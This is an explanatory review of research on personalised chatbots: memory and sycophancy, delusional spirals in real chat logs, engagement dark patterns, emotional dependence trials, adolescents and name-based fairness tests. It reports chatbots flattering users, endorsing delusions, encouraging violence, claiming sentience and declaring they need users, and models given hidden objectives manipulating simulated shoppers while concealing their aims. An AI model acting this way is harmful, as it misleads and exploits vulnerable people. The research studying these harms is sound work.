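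Without any context, the models agreed inappropriately with somewhat over a fifth of the messages on average, so the matching profile raised the rate by about a third. The results with the mismatched profile rule out the extra text as the cause, and those with the technical conversation rule out length alone. Personal conversation also increased agreement, though less than the matching profile did, and it had this effect even when it came from a different imaginary user. Apparently a personal tone can make a model more agreeable even when it gives the model no information about the person asking.

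The profile also has less effect when a long conversation separates it from the question. Compared with the technical conversation alone, adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 3.87 points, a little over half its effect when it came directly before the message. Developers of most products can use this finding because they have some choice over where to put a stored profile and whether to include it at all. For example, a question about whether a medicine is safe rarely needs the user's opinions on medicine.

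The profile added something for all 14 models, but the amount varied widely. It added 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The imaginary users' manner mattered more than their profiles. The models wrongly agreed with 34.2 per cent of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and with 14.0 per cent of those whose writers seemed open to it.

These figures come from a stress test. The researchers wrote each message to suit a particular profile and to draw out agreement, whereas a chatbot's memory of a real user is patchier and most questions are unlikely to prompt flattery. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

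### How agreement may feed delusions

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that a chatbot and its user can strengthen such a belief between them. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. For example, a user might mention a suspicion that colleagues are plotting, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more certain and writes the next message with more conviction. That message becomes part of the text the model works from, so its next reply goes further.

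This account fits what psychiatrists know about vulnerable people. Patients with psychosis tend to draw confident conclusions from little evidence, and many are isolated, so they have fewer friends to question those conclusions. Two members of the team work in British mental-health clinics and have met patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use followed this pattern. But clinicians see people after they have become ill, and a developing illness could itself lead someone to spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. The team acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate in such reports.

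*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tests whether people can avoid being misled by remembering that chatbots flatter. It simulates users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were misled much less often than those who did not, but some were still misled.

A simplified calculation shows how flattery can mislead even a wary user. Suppose a user thinks a theory has a 50 per cent chance of being true and assumes each supportive reply is twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Each such reply doubles the odds, so after ten the user is 99.9 per cent certain. A warier user assumes that half of all replies are flattery, which would come whether or not the theory was true. Each supportive reply now raises the odds by only a quarter, but after ten this user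 is still 90 per cent certain. If the chatbot supports every theory, its replies give neither user any evidence. In the published model, users can also learn how sycophantic the chatbot is, and they quickly become sceptical if it flatters them too much, but moderate flattery is harder to detect.

People have trouble noticing sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used two chatbots to work on problems, one more sycophantic than the other, and only seven described a difference related to agreeableness.

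### Simulated patients and real chat logs

Researchers cannot ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a flattering chatbot, so some have used simulations instead. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. However, the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result shows that this feedback can occur but doesn't show that a normal chatbot would start it.

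In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had ordinary chatbot models talk with simulated users. They based one group of users on the posts of 1,166 people who wrote frequently in Reddit communities on paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, and a comparison group on posters in forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. Over 34 turns, a score for delusion-related language rose in the first group and stayed level or fell in the second. When the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score at each turn, the first group's score fell instead.

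Here too, it is uncertain how much the chatbot contributed. Both groups talked to the same chatbots, so the comparison shows that different simulated users develop differently, but not what the first group would have written to a sensible friend or in a diary. The model playing the user had only five old posts to imitate and may have exaggerated their themes by itself. The improvement when the chatbot received the score is more convincing because only the chatbot's information changed, but it is still an improvement in the language of simulated users.

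*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from real conversations, provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or, in some cases, by their families. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Some users admitted to thinking about violence, and a third of the time the chatbot responded with encouragement. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

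In these logs, chatbots endorsed delusions and worse, at length, with people who came to serious harm. The logs can't show how often this happens or whether the same people would have fallen ill anyway, because the researchers sought out people who had suffered harm, left out logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group. Sycophancy is common in ordinary use, so some of the 80 per cent would probably turn up in harmless conversations too. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Lawsuits over several deaths may reveal more complete records.

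*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same group, used these logs to test whether newer models do better. It took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users, gave each model the real exchange up to a given message and graded its next reply. In the original conversations, 86.2 per cent of the chatbots' replies showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 15.6 per cent.

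About half of that apparent 71-point fall comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. They picked stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and since replies vary by chance, a second attempt would tend to look better. When they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations, its rate was 50.3 per cent. The fairer comparison is between 50.3 and 15.6 per cent, which is still a large improvement. Progress has been uneven, though. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and one version of Grok 4.20 still had a rate of around 70 per cent.

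Chatbots behaved worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. In GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. Sycophancy itself did not clearly increase. Tests on short exchanges will therefore miss some of the failures that matter most to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

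*DelusionEval* measures models' replies but not how those replies affect users. Each new reply continued a conversation that another model had already shaped, and no user read the new reply. If a better model had challenged the delusion at the start, the user might have dropped it or switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

### Keeping people talking

A company that trains a chatbot for approval often gives users what they want at the time, but it may also want them to stay longer or buy something. Dark patterns are design features that steer people against their own interests, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply the term to chatbots, including replies that draw users into longer, more frequent or unintended use.

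A chatbot can do this in the conversation itself, where it is harder to recognise than a hidden cancel button. Some users of companion chatbots report that the chatbot says it needs them, and the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed suggest why this might benefit the company. Conversations tended to go on for substantially longer after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. People who are already attached also write more, so this does not prove that the messages kept them there. But if a company rewards its model for long conversations, the training would favour declarations of affection whichever explanation is right, as long as the two went together.

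A provider can also write its aim into a model's hidden instructions. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a confidential objective and had each advise a simulated user in 1,000 situations, 200 of them about purchases. Another model then scored every four-turn conversation for 15 manipulative tactics, each from 0 to 10. Consumer advice scored more than 26 points out of a possible 150, which put it among the three highest-scoring areas, with life planning and civic questions. The models relied far more on flattering feedback and on concealing their aims than on flatly denying facts, which they never did.

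Four models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored lower than these four although it is about as capable, so capable models are not necessarily manipulative. The researchers also varied the hidden instructions given to DeepSeek-V3.2, and its behaviour changed markedly with both harmful and harmless wording.

The simulated users gave up their own judgement most often when the chatbot used emotional blackmail or encouraged dependence. However, GPT-4o played the users and versions of it also did the scoring, so the study's correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The study did not test whether human shoppers would also give in.

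### Advertising

In advertising, too, tests with people suggest that good copy matters more than knowledge of the individual. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first compared a language model's adverts with human writers' adverts, both tailored to people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants preferred the model's adverts 51.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In a second study, with 800 people, the adverts used general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, and participants preferred the model's adverts 59.1 per cent of the time.

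The contrast is only suggestive, because neither study compared tailored with untailored adverts from the same model and so neither measured the effect of tailoring. The second study also introduced pictures, and choosing the better of two adverts is not the same as buying the product. The figures do show that a company can use a model to produce competitive advertising without a profile of the customer. Recognising an advert as AI-generated put people off, but 29.4 per cent of participants still chose one they knew was made by AI.

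These adverts were separate, and people knew what they were. A chatbot can also work a recommendation into its answer, where it looks like advice. Someone who asks which running shoes suit bad knees has already revealed a physical problem and an intention to buy, so the advertiser hardly needs a stored profile. The chatbot's memory could also supply the user's budget, or show that they tend to follow its suggestions.

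Meguellati and colleagues cite an experiment by Tang and others on personalised adverts inside chatbot replies. Users often failed to notice unlabelled adverts, but labels made them trust the chatbot less and find the adverts more intrusive. A provider therefore loses trust by labelling its adverts honestly, and can avoid that loss by blending them into its advice, at least until users find out.

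## Emotional dependence and over-reliance

People usually come to depend on a chatbot over many conversations, so researchers have to follow users for days or weeks to study dependence. They also have to distinguish between heavy use, attachment, emotional dependence and over-reliance on advice, which people often lump together as chatbot "addiction".

Heavy use means sending many messages or spending a lot of time with a chatbot, which researchers can measure from logs. A translator who works with ChatGPT all day is a heavy user but may have no feelings for it. Attachment is an emotional bond, and it can be harmless. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured attachment mainly by asking people how sad they felt when conversations ended. Emotional dependence is attachment that also causes distress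 or displaces other relationships. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used questions about craving from a scale for dependence on other people, reworded for chatbots.

Researchers can measure over-reliance on advice by counting how many wrong suggestions people accept, but only if somebody knows the right answer. This works for factual questions but hardly at all for personal ones, such as whether to leave a husband. For emotional support, *From Reliance to Overreliance* therefore proposes that reliance is excessive when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. Annotators looked for such behaviour in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one instance in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, though in only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages,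 and signs of harm in 10.5 per cent of the conversations. A company that treated every such message as a sign of harm would therefore raise many false alarms. However, transcripts do not show what happens after the user closes the app, so the true share with harm could be higher.

### The disclosure loop

Altman and Taylor's social penetration theory (1973) holds that people grow close by confiding in each other about more subjects and in more intimate detail. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, use it to explain how someone might become close to a chatbot. Suppose a woman mentions a quarrel with her sister. The chatbot replies warmly and asks how long it has been going on. She feels understood and a little closer to it, so the next evening she also talks about their mother's illness, which gives the chatbot more to respond to.

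Memory could strengthen this loop by making replies more responsive, because the chatbot can ask how the mother's hospital appointment went. It also makes returning easier, since the woman doesn't have to explain her family again, as she would to a new friend or a rival chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which participants felt slightly more understood by a chatbot as the weeks went by, even though it forgot everything between sessions. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The trials used different models and topics, but together they suggest that further conversations do not reliably bring people closer to a chatbot.

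### Five days with and without memory

The DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues, published in September 2026, tested personalisation directly. Participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events. They then spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days getting advice from a chatbot about relationships, such as how to set boundaries or show affection. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot started afresh every day, in the second it received a running summary of the earlier conversations, and in the third it received a profile written from the questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992.

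In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it increasingly competent and useful. Neither memory nor the profile made a significant difference to how close they felt or how fast the feeling grew, even though participants with either feature rated the chatbot as much more personalised than the others did (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the profile).

The published effect size for closeness, 0.19 per session, leaves out lasting differences between people, so it looks larger than an ordinary Cohen's d. Measured against the full spread of ratings, closeness rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation over the five days. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure, which is the most likely explanation. But they gave everyone five sessions rather than randomising exposure, so the order of the topics or growing familiarity with the questions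 might account for some of the change.

After the last session, the researchers measured over-reliance by asking participants to think of unusual uses for a paper clip. An assistant offered 20 suggestions. The researchers considered ten of them plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten impossible, such as slicing bread. Participants expected ten cents for each valid use and another $2 if all 20 of their answers were plausible, so copying every suggestion could cost them money. Those who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more impossible suggestions (d = 0.05 for memory and 0.07 for the profile).

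The memory group did accept about half a suggestion more, out of ten plausible ones, than the group without personalisation (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). This is weak evidence of harm, because accepting a good suggestion is not over-reliance, and the researchers had not planned the test or corrected it for the many others they ran. The task also classed replacing a compass needle as an "impossible" use for a paper clip, although a magnetised one can do this. The suggestions did not draw on anything the chatbot knew about the participants, so the task could detect only trust carried over from the earlier conversations. Someone who rejected the bad suggestions in this task might still follow bad advice on a personal matter such as a marriage.

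The results on disclosure fit the proposed loop better. A language model counted the personal facts, feelings, opinions and experiences in participants' messages. The count rose by 0.16 per session without personalisation and by 0.25 with memory. Participants whose chatbot had memory did not describe their conversations as any more intimate, so they may have revealed more without noticing. This analysis was exploratory too, and the difference in the average count, 3.34 against 3.04, just missed statistical significance after correction.

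Some effects ran counter to the concern that personalisation increases reliance. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than those without personalisation (d = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the profile). The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions on how to personalise, rather than the data, may have put people off. After five days, people whose chatbot had the profile were also more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those without personalisation (d = 0.29). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine than one that recalls earlier conversations, and so is less of a substitute for people, though the trial did not test this explanation.

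### A month with a warmer model

If personal data adds little to attachment, the chatbot's manner may matter more. Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking a model was by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. At the most relationship-seeking setting, the model joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own, while at the least it was formal and avoided any bond. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five vector strengths, to a model with or without memory, and to personal or political topics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

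Compared with the colder models, the warmer ones increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and the feeling of being understood by 10 points. They also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. The effects were strongest at a moderate setting, because the warmest model put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were a little cooler than the setting that produced the most attachment.

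People rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that compares models in single conversations will therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm one a month later. It will also miss users' attachment, which grew over the same weeks.

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, and they worry when the wanting grows while the liking fades. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23.0 per cent of participants. A quarter of people would show it if both ratings drifted up or down at random, so that figure alone is not alarming. The comparison between groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who talked to a warmer rather than a colder model, or one extra person in every 23. Among people who also discussed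 personal matters, the difference was one extra person in every 11. The study measured changes in ratings and did not diagnose anyone, and much of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when people knew that their daily chats were about to end.

Memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious, but not more engaging, and it had no significant effect on emotional or social health. People easily noticed whether the model remembered them. But they also rated warmer models as more personalised even without memory, so a friendly manner can make people feel known.

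At the end of the study, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who did not want to leave but feared instead what would become of the chatbot without them. Human relationships can end when people move away or drift apart, whereas a companion app remains available indefinitely. Knox and colleagues point to a gentler design in some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and left.

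### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how chatbot use affects people's other relationships. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that the chatbot's agreement could do harm.

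By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20). The sycophantic group spent as much time with others as before, so their view of that time seems to have changed. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

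A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how this might happen. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected a friend, relative or partner to need more effort to understand them (d = 0.18), and they felt less need to discuss the problem further (d = 0.26). Friends who hear less about someone's troubles have fewer chances to disagree. However, the longer trial found no drop in time spent with others and did not show that people confided in their friends less.

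Both effects are small, and people with few friends were no more susceptible than others. Letting people choose a chatbot's style may not protect them much, either. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because they thought its advice was more useful.

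### Does heavy use make people lonely?

Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, and several studies associate heavy chatbot use with loneliness. But chatbot use could cause these problems or result from them, and something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could lead to both.

Even in a randomised experiment, groups can easily stop being comparable, as happened in a trial by Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 Americans to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported some small advantages for voice after adjusting for time spent. But the voices had led people to talk for longer, so the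 adjusted groups were no longer strictly comparable. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

People who chose to spend more time on the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign the amount of time, so this finding is observational. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that does not account for changes during the study. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week, for example, may well talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier by the fourth. The link with loneliness was also weak. In the first version, a person one standard deviation above average in daily use scored 0.03 points higher on a four-point loneliness scale, about 0.04 SD.

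Following people for longer helps establish what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of companions predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 had stopped using chatbots. They adjusted for people missing from the second survey, but no statistical adjustment can rule out that the people who kept using companions were those whose lives were already getting worse.

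Taking chatbots away at random avoids this problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Half had to do without them for two weeks and the other half for only one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during the ban.

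Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with one day without it (p = 0.03). People also met others in person more often (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD), without spending significantly less time at work. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the study ended, the difference in loneliness was still there, at 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered.

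Although 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company, some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas that they would otherwise have got from the chatbot. A chatbot may therefore replace small everyday contacts with other people even if its user feels no attachment to it. The questionnaires on craving and sadness would not detect this effect. However, only 7.7 per cent of the answers about social life mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3 per cent reported little or no change.

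People who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, which does not fit the simple idea that every extra hour adds loneliness. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines, though they may also differ from newer users in other ways.

The result still needs repeating. Participants knew how long they were giving up AI, and they were paid $80 for complying in one group but $5.71 in the other, which could have affected their answers and their willingness to stay. Over the two weeks, 14.1 per cent of the long-abstinence group left, compared with 25.7 per cent of the one-day group. A rough calculation suggests that the whole effect would disappear if the people who left the one-day group had become about 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed. That would be a large difference, and the researchers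 got similar results when they adjusted for uneven drop-out, but they could adjust only for factors they had measured.

### What people gain

Chatbots do comfort people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than colder models did. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot also felt better after talking to it than users of the other versions did. Neither trial found that these short-term gains improved general well-being.

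Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed personal troubles for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 SD). But the personal-troubles group was no worse off than a group that talked to the model only once. The researchers suggest that personal conversations may have replaced something more useful, rather than causing harm directly. They did not randomly assign people to the month of chats or the single one, so that comparison is less reliable.

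*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a dedicated AI companion or played word games every day. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a benefit or harm as small as those in the larger trials.

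Other researchers report clearer benefits. De Freitas and others concluded in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026 that AI companions reduce loneliness. In a study of students by Maples and others, some users credited a chatbot with easing their suicidal thoughts. Users' own accounts are weak evidence that the chatbot caused the change, but if even a few are right, the benefit is far greater than a slight change in an average loneliness score.

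The effect of relying on a chatbot may depend largely on what it replaces. Someone who asks it for a recipe instead of phoning their mother loses a conversation, but someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to call may lose nothing. Zhao and colleagues studied people who were willing to go without AI, and their explanation for the fall in loneliness assumes that participants had other people to turn to. Even so, 8.8 per cent of the answers described worse or mixed social contact during the two weeks. The results do not justify taking a companion chatbot away from someone who has no one else.

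### Adolescents

These trials recruited adults, and teenagers may react differently. An adult who confides in a chatbot for a month usually has established friendships to go back to. Teenagers are still learning how to make up after a quarrel or cope with rejection, and a chatbot that never takes offence gives them little practice.

Many teenagers use chatbots socially, though estimates vary. Surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* found that 12 per cent of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16 per cent for casual conversation. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 Common Sense Media estimate that 52 per cent of teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month. The higher figure probably reflects a broader definition of a companion.

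The best-known case is Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. In a lawsuit against Character.AI's maker, his mother alleges that he had become deeply attached to one of its characters, treated it as a romantic partner and withdrew from his life offline. Even if true, these allegations cannot establish whether he would have lived without the app.

Some companies have made such attachments easier to form. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. When xAI added a sexually explicit companion to its Grok app, the iPhone version was reportedly rated for ages 12 and over. Language models also power talking soft toys for children as young as three.

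Researchers would struggle to justify assigning children to a chatbot designed to make them attached to it. A trial like Zhao and colleagues' raises fewer objections, because it takes away a product that participants already use. With parents' consent, researchers could do the same with teenagers who already have a companion chatbot, provided they support any who find the break distressing.

### What short trials of paid adults can miss

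The studies differ a good deal in length and in how many people they lost.

| Study | Length | People | Lost before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 992 | 9.75% after the first session |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 625 | 14.1% (two weeks without AI), 25.7% (one day) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | 15.7% with a chatbot, 10% without |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 11% |
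| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 of 2,539 enrolled | 61%, including exclusions |
| *Living with AI Companions* | about a year | 439 of 1,182 | 62.9% |

Drop-out matters most when people leave for reasons related to the outcome being studied. Participants may stop answering because the chatbot upset them, or because they have become so absorbed in it that they neglect everything else. Fang and colleagues also excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row, which could have removed some of the people who were struggling most.

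A dependent user keeps returning to a chatbot despite wanting to stop, but when researchers pay people to use one at set times, nobody can tell who would have returned anyway. Most participants did little more than the studies required. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. By contrast, the people in the logs of delusional conversations exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots.

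These trials were also a weak test of memory's effects. Five days of relationship advice or a month of short chats give a chatbot much less to draw on than years of work, health questions and family news. Participants also had little reason to put effort into a chatbot that the researchers had chosen and would soon take away. Someone who has told one assistant about their life for three years may find it much harder to leave, but no trial has yet randomly assigned people to use an assistant with or without memory for that long.

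## Unequal treatment of users

A chatbot can give good answers on average and still serve some users worse than others. Fair treatment of a chatbot's own users, called first-person fairness, is harder to define than equal approval rates for loans, partly because users want some differences in how the chatbot responds to them.

Suppose an accountant and a twelve-year-old both ask how compound interest works. Identical answers would treat them equally, but would be too basic for the accountant or too hard for the child. A fair chatbot might instead give answers that are equally accurate and equally useful, but then someone has to judge what is useful to each user. Fairness also depends on what information the chatbot uses to adapt its answers. Simplifying an explanation because the user asked for that respects their wishes, whereas simplifying it because the user is called Ashley relies on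 a guess about women.

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI give arguments for and against tailoring replies to a user's name. Names are unreliable evidence of gender or ethnicity, which is a reason to ignore them. But if most people in a group prefer a certain kind of reply, tailoring replies to the group could satisfy more users overall. A user with an Asian-sounding name who gets a list of Asian restaurants might be pleased or annoyed. The team therefore concentrated on differences that few people would defend, namely lower-quality replies and replies that perpetuate a harmful stereotype.

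### Swapping the name

To find such differences, the team took the first messages of real chats and had a model answer each one several times, changing only the user's stored name. Any systematic difference between the replies therefore had to come from the name. The team compared names typical of women with names typical of men, and also compared names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. According to Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats at the time, and the name was its most common single memory.

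GPT-4o then compared the replies in pairs, so staff did not have to read private conversations. For each pair, it judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which reply had gone to which name. In an earlier version that included this information, GPT-4o rated nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after the researchers swapped the labels, although the two judgements could not both be right.

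Because replies vary by chance, some pairs will look stereotyped even if the name has no effect. The harmful-stereotype score corrects for this by subtracting the pairs that show the same stereotype in reverse:

score = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

The request for five "ECE" projects shows how this works. When the stored name was Anthony, 5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies suggested projects in early childhood education and 95 per cent suggested engineering. For Ashley the split was nearly even, at 48 and 52 per cent. Take education as the 48 per cent, and count a pair as stereotyped if Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering. For replies drawn at random:

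stereotyped pairs = 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.456

reversed pairs = 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.026

score = 0.456 − 0.026 = 0.43

This is simply the difference between the two education shares, 48 minus 5, or 43 percentage points. (With Ashley's shares the other way round, it would be 47.) The same holds for any two shares. If women get education replies with probability p and men with probability q, then:

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

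If both names got education replies half the time, a quarter of the pairs would look stereotyped and another quarter reversed, so the score would be zero. In this simple case, the method compares two rates, much as a regulator would with loans. This works only because the replies fall into two kinds and every mixed pair counts as either stereotyped or reversed. Stories and business plans are harder to categorise, so their score depends on GPT-4o's judgement of each pair.

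A single request is weak evidence, however, because changing "5" to "some" brought the score down to zero. The team therefore averaged the score over many requests. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as scores of 0.4 and −0.4 would, but the team rarely found negative scores.

### Small differences between names

The results date from 2024 and cover six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, which newer ones have since replaced. In 100,000 real chats with GPT-4o mini, responses did not differ significantly between names in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. The score for harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent on ordinary English requests and highest in open-ended writing. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2 per cent, while the other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task.

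Eloundou and colleagues also tested models before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that can teach a chatbot to flatter. On the tasks they compared, stereotyping was roughly 3 to 12 times as high before that stage as after it. The same kind of training can therefore reduce one harm and increase another, depending on what it rewards.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) puts the overall rate of stereotyped differences in replies at around 0.1 per cent and acknowledges that even rare patterns could do harm in aggregate. If ChatGPT knows the user's name in 150,000 out of a million chats, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean that, on balance, about 150 replies would have been different in a stereotyped way if the name had suggested the other gender. The users who received those replies probably wouldn't notice.

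The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender. GPT-4o found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, except in travel, but its ratings also matched those of human raters less often. The two sets of ratings agreed on the direction of a gender stereotype in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for Black and White names, 68 per cent for Asian and White names and 42 per cent for Hispanic and White names. The lower rate of racial stereotypes may be partly due to GPT-4o missing stereotypes that people would have noticed.

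The test's larger limitation is that it changes only the name. Real women and men also differ in what they ask about and how they write, which the test deliberately holds constant. It covers only the first message of a chat, in English, with two genders and four racial groups. Outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis because the chats are private, but other researchers can run the test on public requests because OpenAI published the format in which ChatGPT receives a user's details.

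OpenAI still uses a version of the test. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which a user gives a name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. On more than 600 difficult requests, GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, or slightly better. OpenAI had picked requests that brought out a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. It considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the results by ten to estimate everyday bias. Requests that brought out bias in a 2024 model may not bring out whatever stereotypes newer models have, and this version compares only male and female names.

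### Advice after a real conversation

Chatbot users reveal something about themselves through their writing, even if they never give their name. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether this affects the advice users get in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with various chatbots, along with those people's age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it, and compared the answers of two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3.

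The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each called for a yes-or-no answer or a single number, and the answer should not have depended on who was asking. A salary question, for example, specified the job, the employer, the location and the applicant's education and experience. A doctor checked that the medical questions met this condition.

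The answers varied with the user's identity. In some areas, more than half of the questions produced significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. Both models recommended lower starting salaries for non-White users than for White users, and Llama 3 recommended higher salaries for women than for men. With both models, women and non-binary people were less likely than men to get the answer that they qualified for benefits. Older people got less encouragement than younger people to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

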